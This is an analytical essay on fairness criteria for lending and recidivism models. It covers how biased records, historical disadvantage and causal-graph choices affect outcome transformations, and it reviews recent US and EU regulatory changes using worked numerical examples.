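In the mortgage experiment, the model met the criteria on transformed outcomes, but no informative model could have met them all on the recorded ones. Which outcomes deserve more trust depends on why the recorded base rates differ. Leininger and colleagues assume that the whole difference comes from historical discrimination and biased data collection, which are separate problems. Biased data collection puts false entries in the records, whereas historical discrimination can make one group poorer and more likely to default even when every entry is true. Records of decisions, such as loan refusals, fall in between because the entry is accurate but the decision may have been unfair.

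### Three reasons for unequal base rates

COMPAS is meant to predict reoffending, but the Broward County data record only arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some defendants with no new arrest probably did reoffend. If police catch reoffenders in one group more often, fairness tests that use arrests may give misleading results.

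If 60% of Black and 60% of white defendants reoffended, and police caught 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones, the records would show re-arrest rates of 51% and 39%, as they do. The records would look the same if police caught 85% of reoffenders in both groups and the true reoffending rates were 60% and 46%.

When records are wrong, a transformed outcome is an estimate of whether a person reoffended, and that estimate can be poor even if the groups really are alike. With white defendants as the reference, a transformation would lower the Black re-arrest rate to 39% by erasing about 440 re-arrests. In the example with equal true rates, those 440 people did reoffend, assuming that every arrest followed a real offense. The records' actual errors are the missing offenses of about 330 Black and 515 white defendants whom police never caught, and the transformation would correct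 none of them. The base rates would match, but the number of wrong labels would rise from about 850 to about 1,290. The method helps only if the reference group has the more accurate records.

Suppose again that half of each group has low debt, and that 42% of low-debt blue borrowers and 22% of low-debt green borrowers have a recorded failure to repay. Suppose also that a lender earns $3,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $7,000 on one that fails, so it breaks even at a risk of 30%. Using recorded outcomes, the lender refuses the 500 low-debt blue applicants. After a transformation with green as the reference, their estimated risk is 22%, and the lender approves them all, expecting 110 failures and a profit of $400,000. If a servicing company wrongly logged some blue borrowers' payments as missed, and the applicants' true risk is 22%, the lender will earn that profit, and reliable borrowers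 will no longer be refused loans because of the company's error.

Now suppose the records are accurate, and low-debt blue borrowers default more often because employers underpay them. The 22% figure is then the risk they would have without that pay gap. As a standard for judging predictions, it is an ideal that no later observation of these borrowers can confirm, because they have to repay out of their actual wages. Of the 500 whom the lender approves, 210 default, and the lender loses $600,000. The other 290 get loans they can repay and would not otherwise have received, but the pay gap does not change.

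Refusals raise a different difficulty. The mortgage data record lenders' decisions, so a transformed outcome estimates what lenders would have decided if race had made no difference. That question is factual but hypothetical. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a National Consumer Law Center press release, reports that lenders deny mortgages to applicants of color more often than to white applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and loan sizes. This gives some reason to suspect bias, although unrecorded differences could account for some of the gap.

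An applicant whom lenders refused because of race has a strong claim to the decision they would otherwise have received. But even if a lender could estimate fair decisions perfectly, it still wouldn't know who will repay. It could approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. This would cost money, but the lender would then have repayment data on those applicants instead of an assumption.

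Gaps in practice probably have several causes. If half of the lender's 20-point gap comes from bookkeeping errors and half from low pay, the true risk of the low-debt blue applicants is 32%, and approving all 500 would lose $100,000. The loan graph cannot separate these causes because it has a single variable for failure to repay. An analyst could use two variables, one for what the borrower did and one for what the servicer recorded. An arrow from the group into the record would then represent error, and arrows into the borrower's behavior would represent real differences.

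### We're all equal, or what you see is what you get

In *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2016), Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian argued that different fairness methods depend on different, often unstated, assumptions about data. They distinguish the construct space, which contains the traits that matter for a decision but that nobody can observe directly, from the observed space, which contains the measurements that stand in for those traits. For a loan, the trait might be reliability with money, and the measurements might be a credit score and a record of past defaults.

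Under the "we're all equal" assumption, the groups are essentially alike in the traits being measured, so any gap in the measurements comes from how people produced or recorded them. Under "what you see is what you get", the measurements reflect those traits with little distortion. Equalizing base rates corrects the data if the first assumption holds but distorts them if the second does, so the same method can be fair under one assumption and unfair under the other.

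Leininger and colleagues note that the FiND world and "we're all equal" both lead to the condition that the outcome is independent of the group. They also cite Reuben Binns's argument that the apparent conflict between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups depends on which worldview a decision-maker adopts. But "we're all equal" can be a claim about real people, while the FiND world is fictitious by definition, so an analyst can construct one even if the groups differ in every relevant trait.

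Whether the groups are alike also depends on which trait the decision-maker has in mind. Blue and green borrowers may be equally careful with money, yet blue borrowers may have less left at the end of the month. Someone who thinks loans should reward care will see recorded defaults as a distorted measure, while someone who thinks loans should go to people who can repay them will see recorded defaults as a good one. These two people could agree on every fact about the borrowers and still test the model against different outcomes.

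Evidence can show that a measurement is faulty, but it cannot determine which trait a decision should depend on. Surveys of crime victims, for example, count offenses that never led to an arrest, and repayment records can show whether a lender's refusals were justified.

### Fairness constraints that recover the truth

If records contain errors, a model that satisfies a fairness criterion may predict true outcomes better than one trained only for accuracy. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, simulated fair labels for their test data and found that fairness and accuracy rose together. Leininger and colleagues present their work as a causal explanation of this finding.

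Blum and Stangl (2020) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that training on biased data under a constraint called equal opportunity can recover the best model for the true data. Equal opportunity requires the model to approve the same share of each group among people with the favorable outcome, which is one of the two conditions of error rate balance.

An example shows why. Suppose each group has 600 strong applicants, of whom 90% would repay, and 400 weak ones, of whom 10% would repay. The best rule is to approve the strong applicants. Now suppose that a servicer wrongly records half of the blue borrowers who repaid as failures:

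| | Green, true and recorded | Blue, true | Blue, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants who repaid | 540 of 600 | 540 of 600 | 270 of 600 |
| Weak applicants who repaid | 40 of 400 | 40 of 400 | 20 of 400 |

Only 45% of strong blue applicants have a record of repaying, so a model trained purely for accuracy rejects every blue applicant. That violates equal opportunity, because the model approves 93% of the green applicants with a record of repaying (540 of 580) and none of the blue ones. Approving the strong applicants in both groups satisfies equal opportunity, because it also approves 93% of the blue applicants with a record of repaying (270 of 290). This rule has the highest accuracy on the records of any that meet the constraint, so training under that constraint produces it.

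| Rule | Accuracy on the records | Accuracy on the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Approve strong green applicants only | 80.5% | 66% |
| Approve strong applicants in both groups | 77.5% | 90% |

Measured on the records, fairness appears to lower accuracy by 3 points, but it actually raises it by 24. The fair rule also fails error rate balance and predictive parity on the records. It approves 46% of the blue applicants with a recorded failure and 14% of the green ones, and 45% of its blue approvals and 90% of its green ones have a record of repaying. A lender that insisted on either criterion would therefore reject the most accurate rule available, even though that rule meets all four criteria on the true outcomes.

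The result depends on the groups really being alike. If only 400 blue applicants were strong, the best rule would approve 86% of blue repayers and 93% of green ones, so the constraint would exclude it. The errors must also be unrelated to the features. If the servicer had misrecorded only strong blue repayers, approving the strong applicants would again violate the constraint on the records. Finally, the method can tolerate only so many errors. In the example, it works as long as the servicer misrecords fewer than 89% of blue repayers, or fewer than 56% if blue applicants are four-fifths of the total.

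Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extended the proof to other distributions, kinds of noise and classes of model. Their general version assumes that the best model for the true data is already fair and robust, so a lender cannot use the theorems to learn whether its groups are alike. The tests in *ABCFair* avoid this circularity by comparing biased labels with unbiased ones.

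These results concern constraints on training, but the example also shows what transforming the labels can do. With green as the reference, fairadapt would change recorded failures to repayments at random among similar blue borrowers until their rates matched the green ones. Both rates would then be correct, and wrong labels would fall from 290 to about 136. The remaining wrong labels would include some borrowers who repaid but are recorded as failing and some who failed but are recorded as repaying. A model trained on these labels would approve the right applicants, but the labels would be a poor basis for judging any one borrower.

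### Correcting historical disadvantage

If the recorded outcomes are accurate but the difference in base rates between groups is unjust, transforming the outcomes doesn't make them more accurate, so the argument for it has to be moral or legal. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) make such an argument in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*. They call a fairness metric "bias preserving" if a perfect predictor of the recorded outcomes always satisfies it, as is the case for equal error rates and predictive parity. Demographic parity is "bias transforming" because a perfect predictor violates it whenever base rates differ.

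Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell object that bias-preserving metrics treat the present distribution of outcomes as a neutral starting point. A lender can meet such a metric and still pass on the effects of past discrimination. They read EU non-discrimination law as meant to level the playing field as well as to stop new discrimination, so an organization that uses a bias-preserving metric to make decisions about people may have to justify the resulting gaps. They recommend bias-transforming metrics instead.

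Transforming the outcomes has a similar effect on the other criteria. A perfect predictor of the lender's transformed outcomes approves both groups at the same rate, so balancing error rates on those outcomes no longer preserves the gap in the recorded outcomes.

There is evidence that disadvantage can persist for generations without such intervention. Rouzer puts the gap in homeownership between Black and white Americans at 30 percentage points in 2022, wider than in 1960. Housing wealth also helps people qualify for later loans, so being refused a loan today can make someone look riskier to lenders later.

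Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue the opposite in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, favoring a rule that estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible and applies one cut-off to everyone. Loi and Heitz (2022) explain in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that a parole board following this rule would hold every prisoner to the same standard of expected harm. Any other rule means refusing someone with a lower risk than a person accepted from the other group.

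In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues used the Broward County data to compare rules for detaining 30% of defendants before trial. They estimated that detaining equal shares of each racial group would raise violent crime by about 9% compared with detaining the riskiest defendants, and that 17% of the people detained would be low-risk. But they treated recorded arrests as an accurate measure of reoffending. If police catch white reoffenders less often than Black reoffenders, the "riskiest" 30% partly reflects gaps in the arrest records, and parity would do less harm than they estimated.

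For the lender with accurate records, each loan to a low-debt blue applicant loses $1,200 on average. A government guarantee could cover that loss, letting the lender approve the same 500 people, and the $600,000 would appear in a public budget. If the lender trains its model on transformed outcomes, the same subsidy comes out of its profits or other customers' interest payments, and the model predicts a 22% risk. Keeping both predictions would be safer. The lender could use the one based on recorded outcomes to set aside money for losses and the one based on transformed outcomes to decide whom to help.

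Borrowers may also need an accurate risk estimate. Loi and Heitz argue that scores with different meanings for different groups are unfair if and only if they leave one group worse off. Suppose a blue applicant uses the lender's score to decide whether a loan is affordable. If the score puts their risk at 22% when it is really 42%, they may take on a debt they would have declined. A green applicant with the same score gets an accurate estimate. The score may therefore help blue applicants get loans but hurt those who use it to plan.

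### US lending law

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, a neutral practice that harms one group more without a legitimate justification. Causal pre-processing reduces disparities in impact by treating applicants' data differently depending on their group.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers every kind of credit. In its April final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB observed that directly considering a protected trait when evaluating an application would typically be disparate treatment. Both fairadapt and residual-based warping directly use the protected trait to transform a new applicant's features. A US lender that used either method to decide on loans would therefore probably violate the act, even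 if its aim was to undo discrimination.

It is less clear whether a lender may transform only its training data and then use a model that ignores group. The CFPB worried that disparate-impact liability might push lenders to consider protected traits when they design policies, which it regards as contrary to the act's purpose. Relabeling past borrowers by race would involve considering a protected trait in this way. Regulation B also limits when a lender may collect data on these traits. Several lenders and trade groups asked the agency to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' demographics from proxies to check their own compliance.

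The act contains an exception for special purpose credit programs, which serve people who would otherwise be denied credit or get it on worse terms. Under the earlier rules, a lender could reserve such a program for people who shared a trait like race or sex. According to *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB's summary page for the regulation, the April rule ended this for race, color, national origin and sex, and added further requirements that for-profit lenders must meet. Volkova (2026) reported in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* that seven federal agencies also withdrew 2022 guidance in August that had encouraged the programs. For-profit lenders have therefore lost the most direct legal way to openly correct historical disadvantage.

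The same rule removed the "effects test", under which lenders could be liable for disparate impact. The CFPB reasoned that the act has no wording about the effects of a lender's actions, unlike the Fair Housing Act, which forbids making housing "otherwise" unavailable because of race. Opponents pointed to decades of consistent interpretation and to a 1976 Senate report stating that courts and agencies were free to consider effects. The agency counted two federal appeals courts that had accepted disparate-impact claims under the act and two that had assumed such claims were possible. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.

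The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, which also describes a suit in the federal court for the District of Columbia to overturn it. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another suit on October 29. In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

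Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them. State laws also remain in force, and a lender that adopts a neutral criterion as a proxy for race still commits disparate treatment, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a law blog. A mortgage lender whose model refuses more Black applicants therefore needs a legitimate justification. The obvious one is that the model predicts repayment, and the lender would need data on actual repayments to show this. Good results on transformed outcomes would not help much with that defense.

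The CFPB also reads the act as not covering the indirect effects of neutral practices without discriminatory intent, whereas Bothmann, Peters and Bischl hold that bans on discrimination cover indirect effects.

### EU law

The EU's data protection rules generally bar organizations from processing data on race, ethnic origin, religion or health, which makes bias harder to measure and correct. The EU's AI Act of 2024 made an exception for developers of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes most credit scoring of individuals. They could process such data to detect and correct bias if it was strictly necessary, if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work, and if they deleted the data once they had corrected the bias.

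The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act in July 2026. The exception now covers developers and users of all AI systems and models, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The European Commission had proposed relaxing "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but the Parliament and the Council kept the strict version. The amendments also moved the deadlines for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so European lenders have more time before the full obligations apply.

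The exception suits a lender that transforms its past data once, trains a model and then deletes the ethnicity data. It suits fairadapt and warping less well, because they require every new applicant's group for as long as the model is in use. A lender using them would have to argue that asking each applicant for their ethnicity is strictly necessary, even though other methods can narrow the gaps without it. A lender that adjusts for gender does not need the exception, because gender is not a specially protected kind of data.

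Permission to process data also does not give a lender permission to treat people differently. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 forbids less favorable treatment on grounds of racial or ethnic origin in access to services, including loans. If two applicants have identical finances and the lender approves only the one whose debt it has adjusted for ethnicity, the other could complain of direct discrimination. The directive allows member states to adopt measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin, but a bank acting on its own could not easily rely on that provision because it addresses governments.

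## What if only some causal paths are unfair, or the causal model is wrong?

In the strict FiND world, group membership has no effect on anything, which is why all four criteria can hold there. But a lender might think some real-world effects of group membership are acceptable grounds for a decision. It might also draw the wrong causal graph and remove effects that do not exist.

### Effects that people accept

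The standard example is a dispute over admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, which accepted a smaller share of women than of men. Women applied more often to competitive departments, and after adjusting for department their chances were slightly better than men's. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls department choice a "resolving variable", meaning one that the protected attribute affects in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows "unresolved discrimination" if a causal path runs from the attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

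US discrimination law has a similar idea, "business necessity", which lets an employer use a trait that matters for the job even if one group has it less often. The same variable can be acceptable in one setting and not in another. In Plečko and Meinshausen's example, an employer might fairly consider physical strength when hiring for manual work, but a college might choose to ignore it when recruiting for an athletics program.

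Bothmann and colleagues, who remove every path on legal grounds, concede in *What Is Fairness?* that the legal norms may change.

### A separate rule for each path

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, use business necessity to connect demographic parity (also called statistical parity) with predictive parity. They divide the gap between two groups into direct, indirect and spurious effects, where spurious effects are due to variables such as age. Someone then decides which effects are acceptable.

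In earlier work on path-specific fairness, an unacceptable path must contribute nothing to the gap in predictions, but an acceptable path can contribute any amount. Plečko and Bareinboim keep this rule for unacceptable paths and add a requirement they call causal predictive parity, under which an acceptable path must contribute as much to the gap in predictions as it does to the gap in recorded outcomes.

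Their reason comes from a theorem about predictive parity in graphs without variables like age. The theorem splits the difference in outcomes between blue and green people with the same prediction into two terms. Suppose that being blue adds 10 points to every borrower's risk of default, and that the lender has a calibrated score. Blue borrowers who score 60% would have a 50% risk if they were green, so the group effect is +10 points. But they have better finances than green borrowers who score 60%, which contributes −10 points. The terms cancel, and 60% of borrowers with that score default in both groups.

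The lender cannot change the first term, because it depends only on how group affects repayment. The lender controls the second term by choosing who gets the same score. If it gave equal scores to people with equal finances, nothing would cancel the first term, and predictive parity would fail by 10 points. So a predictor has to reproduce the effect of group to achieve predictive parity but suppress that effect to achieve demographic parity.

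If no causal path is acceptable, the predictor should satisfy demographic parity. If every path is acceptable, the best available risk estimate is sufficient, since a score equal to the true risk given group and features always satisfies predictive parity. Other choices fall between these two cases.

### A loan with two paths

Suppose the lender's 2,000 borrowers differ in debt, and that group affects failure to repay both through debt and directly:

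| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Have high debt | 50% | 25% |
| Fail to repay, among those with high debt | 70% | 60% |
| Fail to repay, among those with low debt | 30% | 20% |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |

Blue borrowers fail 10 points more often at either level of debt, which is the direct effect. High debt raises the risk by 40 points and is 25 points more common among blue borrowers, so the path through debt adds another 10 points. The two effects together make up the 20-point gap in base rates.

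The lender decides that debt is a fair reason to refuse a loan but the direct effect is not, because it suspects the servicing company of treating blue borrowers more harshly. With green as the reference group, the transformation leaves everyone's debt unchanged and gives blue borrowers the green failure rates of 60% and 20%. The blue base rate falls to 40%, and the green base rate stays at 30%.

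Plečko and Meinshausen show that when a model predicts the transformed outcomes as well as possible, each group's average prediction equals the average outcome the reference group would have with that group's values of the resolving variables. For example, green borrowers with blue borrowers' debts would fail to repay 40% of the time, so the average predicted failure rate for blue borrowers is 40%. If a resolving variable affects the outcome and differs between the groups, the transformed base rates will generally differ too.

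The best score on the transformed data is 60% for high debt and 20% for low debt, so a lender with a cut-off of 50% flags everyone with high debt:

| | Transformed outcomes (blue / green) | Recorded outcomes (blue / green) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% / 30% | 50% / 30% |
| Selection rate | 50% / 25% | 50% / 25% |
| FPR | 33% / 14% | 30% / 14% |
| FNR | 25% / 50% | 30% / 50% |
| PPV | 60% / 60% | 70% / 60% |

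Predictive parity holds on the transformed outcomes, but the other three criteria fail. Chouldechova's identity applies again, with base rates of 40% and 30%. On the recorded outcomes, all four criteria fail.

Leininger and colleagues' result that all four criteria hold at once does not extend to worlds where some causal paths are acceptable. They call the extension to such worlds "straightforward", given suitable pre-processing methods. The transformation itself does extend easily, and fairadapt already accepts a list of resolving variables.

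Removing part of the gap in base rates still lowers the minimum total unfairness. By Matsui Smola and Smola's bound, a classifier with a signal of 0.4 must have at least 8 points of total unfairness when base rates differ by 20 points, and at least 4 when they differ by 10.

The lender also has to transform the outcomes, even if it only wants to correct the features. Suppose blue borrowers more often hold a store card, which has no effect on repayment, and the lender accepts this difference as a free choice. If it corrects the other features but keeps the recorded outcomes, a model will learn that cardholders fail to repay more often, because the card is a proxy for being blue. Plečko and Meinshausen found this problem in a small linear model. They therefore require the gap in predictions to be no larger than the gap the accepted variables cause.

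### What the spectrum reconciles

Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that demographic parity and predictive parity are complementary, and that practitioners no longer face a "false dichotomy". But in the loan example, the predictor that accepts only debt violates both criteria on the recorded outcomes. Their method reconciles the reasons behind the criteria by applying each to different paths, but the criteria themselves still conflict.

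Their test also compares only averages, so a predictor can pass it without satisfying predictive parity. Suppose the lender accepts both paths and flags each borrower with a probability equal to their risk. Each path then contributes equally to the flags and the outcomes. But 58% of flagged blue borrowers fail to repay (290 of 500), compared with 40% of flagged green borrowers (120 of 300).

Flags from a cut-off can fail the test even when the score passes. Debt causes a 10-point gap in both the score above and the outcomes, but flagging everyone with high debt widens the gap to 25 points. Plečko and Bareinboim apply the same test to scores and flags, so a lender has to check both.

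They tried the method on the COMPAS data, comparing white and non-white defendants. They imagined a court that accepts differences due to age and sex but not the direct effect of race or its indirect effect through juvenile offenses, prior offenses and the degree of the charge. With fairadapt they then built a predictor that meets these terms. The columns show how many points each path adds to the gap between non-white and white defendants:

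| Path | Re-arrest | Northpointe's predictions | Adjusted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 | 6.0 | −0.7 |
| Through offenses and charge | 5.1 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| Age and sex | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Total | 8.2 | 17.5 | 2.3 |

The margins of error are 1 to 3 points. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that Northpointe's predictions violate the legal doctrines against discrimination and that the adjusted ones do not.

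The 6-point direct effect is weaker evidence of unfairness than it looks, because "direct" means only that the effect does not pass through a variable in the graph. COMPAS has no question about race, so the effect must come from answers or records that the dataset lacks. A fuller dataset might show that it runs through a factor a court would accept, such as a recent conviction elsewhere, or one it would reject.

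Plečko and Bareinboim then varied which paths they accepted, always removing the direct effect. Accepting no paths gave the smallest gap in selection rates and the largest violation of predictive parity. Accepting both the indirect and the spurious paths gave the largest gap, the smallest violation and more accurate predictions. Age and sex made little difference. The experiments did not cover error rates.

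### Equality among people with the same debt

A lender that accepts debt as a legitimate reason for differences between groups can still ask for equal treatment among people with the same debt. Because the transformation has removed every other effect of group membership, the remaining features and the outcome have the same distribution in both groups at each level of debt. The argument for the strict FiND world therefore applies separately to each level.

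Suppose the model also uses another transformed feature, and so flags some people at each level of debt. These are its results on the transformed outcomes:

| | Selection rate (blue / green) | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 68% / 68% | 50% / 50% | 20% / 20% | 71% / 71% |
| Low debt | 16% / 16% | 10% / 10% | 60% / 60% | 50% / 50% |
| Everyone | 42% / 29% | 23% / 16% | 30% / 40% | 67% / 62% |

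All four criteria hold among people with high debt and among people with low debt, but none holds overall, because blue borrowers are more likely to have high debt. Anyone who thinks debt is a fair reason for treating borrowers differently can defend the overall gaps in the last row by pointing to the equal results in the first two. But a blue borrower who would repay still has a 23% risk of being wrongly flagged, compared with 16% for a green one. If the difference in debt is due to past discrimination, equal treatment at each level of debt will not satisfy that borrower.

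Conditional criteria also do not remove the conflict created by the recorded outcomes. Among borrowers with high debt, 70% of the blue group and 60% of the green group failed to repay, so equal error rates and predictive parity still conflict within that level. Only the conditional version of demographic parity carries over. With many accepted variables, each combination may also contain too few people to compare the groups usefully.

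### A missing arrow

If the lender omits the arrow from group to debt, it gets the same result as if it had accepted debt as a legitimate reason. The transformation leaves debts alone, and the base rates end at 40% and 30%. The lender can notice this error because the transformation was supposed to remove the gap. Adding an unnecessary arrow usually does less harm. If group has no effect on a variable and nothing else links the two, the groups' distributions of that variable already match, so the transformation changes little.

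In *Privilege Scores*, Bothmann and colleagues repeated their simulation with one arrow missing. Group affected age, but the graph they gave to fairadapt and warping left that arrow out. The table shows how far the methods' privilege scores were from the true ones:

| | Correct graph (fairadapt / warping) | Arrow missing (fairadapt / warping) |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | −0.1 / 0.2 points | 3.7 / 0.1 points |
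| Typical error for one person | 10 / 11 points | 15 / 13 points |

Both methods got worse for individuals, and fairadapt also became biased on average. Bothmann and colleagues infer that warping seems more robust, and they chose it for their main results. The result comes from one error in a graph with few variables, and the study did not measure the four criteria under that error.

### A hidden common cause

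An error of this kind can produce a group difference where none existed. Suppose repayment depends only on whether a borrower's family can help in an emergency, which the lender does not record. Half of each group has such help. Of these borrowers, 10% fail to repay, compared with 50% of the rest, so the base rate of default is 30% in both groups. Everyone without help takes on high debt. A broker also steers half of the blue borrowers with family help into high debt.

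| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among those with high debt | 275 of 750 (37%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Failures among those with low debt | 25 of 250 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| All failures | 300 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |

Neither group nor debt actually affects repayment. But if the lender analyzes these counts with the usual graph, it will conclude that being blue raises the risk by 6.7 points through debt and lowers it by 6.7 points directly. If it accepts the path through debt as fair and removes the direct effect, the transformation will raise the failure rate of blue borrowers with high debt to 50% and the blue base rate to 40%. It would change the labels of 100 blue borrowers from repaid to failed, and the lender would explain the new gap as a fair consequence of debt.

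The strict version avoids this by removing both paths. The blue debts and outcomes then take on the green distribution, both base rates are 30%, and all four criteria hold on the transformed data. Hidden causes of debt and repayment can still make individual values wrong, but they do not affect the comparison between groups if they are unrelated to group. Accepting some paths requires more causal knowledge than removing them all, because the lender must separate effects that the strict version removes together.

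Zheng and colleagues explain that CausalPre doesn't need a full graph because it aims only for "justifiable fairness", which rules out influence on the outcome except through admissible variables. An analyst can therefore leave the relationships among some variables unspecified. A hidden cause like family help could mislead this analysis too.

### Graphs learned from data

Leininger and colleagues assumed their causal graphs and left it to future work to test how their results change when the graphs are learned from data. Causal discovery algorithms try to infer a graph from patterns of independence in the data. Different graphs can imply the same patterns, so the algorithms often find a link between two variables without finding its direction.

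Kilbertus and colleagues prove a related limit using two causal graphs that can generate the same data, including the same predictions from the best possible model. If a certain feature is resolving, those predictions show unresolved discrimination in one graph but not in the other. No criterion computed from the data alone, including the four here, can tell these cases apart.

Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, show how much the choice of algorithm can matter. They looked in the Adult census data for paths to income from race, sex, age and marital status. They ran three common procedures on the same variables:

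| Procedure | How it works | Paths to income |
|---|---|---|
| PC | removes links between variables that are independent given others, then looks for directions | sex has a direct arrow and several indirect paths, through marital status, relationship, type of employer and working hours |
| GES | adds and removes arrows to improve a measure of fit | sex keeps a direct arrow, but race has no path |
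| FCI | resembles PC but allows for hidden common causes | only marital status has a path whose directions are all settled |

No path from any of the four attributes appeared with settled directions in all three graphs, and the differences matter greatly for pre-processing. An analyst who trusted the GES graph would find no effect of race to remove and would leave the data unchanged. One who used the PC graph to adjust for sex would change people's marital status and working hours as well as their incomes, while one who used the FCI graph would have no settled basis for changing anything because of sex.

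Zanna and colleagues present the case as an illustration and do not claim that the three graphs are equally plausible, and knowledge about the world can rule out some of them. The data also contain no direct measure of discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education, so a missing path does not show that race has no effect on income. Zanna and colleagues recommend a "Causal Card" that records the assumptions behind a fairness claim, what the data omit, and whether the claim holds under other plausible graphs. They rate their own example "assumption-sensitive / unresolved".

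*Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (2024) describes a way to train fair predictors when the direction of some arrows in a causal graph is unknown. Its main simulations use ten random graphs for each setting and 1,000 observations per graph. The incomplete graphs come from the true ones, so the known links are correct. The paper separately examines graphs learned from data.

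### Is race a cause at all?

Every graph here has arrows leading out of the protected attribute, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) object to in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*. A causal graph assumes that we can change one arrow without changing anything else, including the meaning of the variable where the arrow starts. They argue that this is false of sex because many of its supposed effects, such as how others treat women, are part of what it means to be a woman in a given society, rather than separate events caused by a bodily trait. They extend the argument to race.

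Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, similarly question claims such as "she would have got the loan if she had been white". To decide whether that is true, we need to know what would count as the same person with a different race. They conclude that social categories often cannot be changed in this way, and that assuming they can be may produce misleading results in high-stakes decisions.

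Kilbertus and colleagues accept that it is hard to imagine intervening on race or gender, and impossible to do so in a randomized trial. They suggest intervening on a proxy instead, such as a person's name, since a researcher can send out identical loan applications under different names. A predictor does not discriminate based on a proxy if its predictions would have the same distribution whatever value we gave the proxy. If a loan officer grants lower credit limits to people with names typical of one group, a model can still use the credit limit as long as it also uses the name to cancel the name's influence.

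Canceling the influence of names addresses a narrower problem. It leaves every other difference between the groups in place, so base rates will usually still differ and the criteria will still conflict.

Bothmann and colleagues' method leaves everyone's race as it is, so it meets Kasirzadeh and Smart's objection better than Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's. In the FiND world, a person is still Black but being Black has no consequences, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that the category would keep its meaning. Their objection is even more serious for path-specific methods. If being poorer is part of what it means to belong to a group in a particular society, we cannot separate the direct effect of group membership from its effect through debt.

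A more modest reply is to drop the causal claim. The transformation matches the groups' data among people of the same age whether or not group is a cause, so all four criteria can still hold on the transformed data. But the lender can no longer say that the transformed outcomes are the ones blue borrowers would have had without discrimination. It needs another argument for judging people by those outcomes, such as the claim that society should share the cost of the difference.
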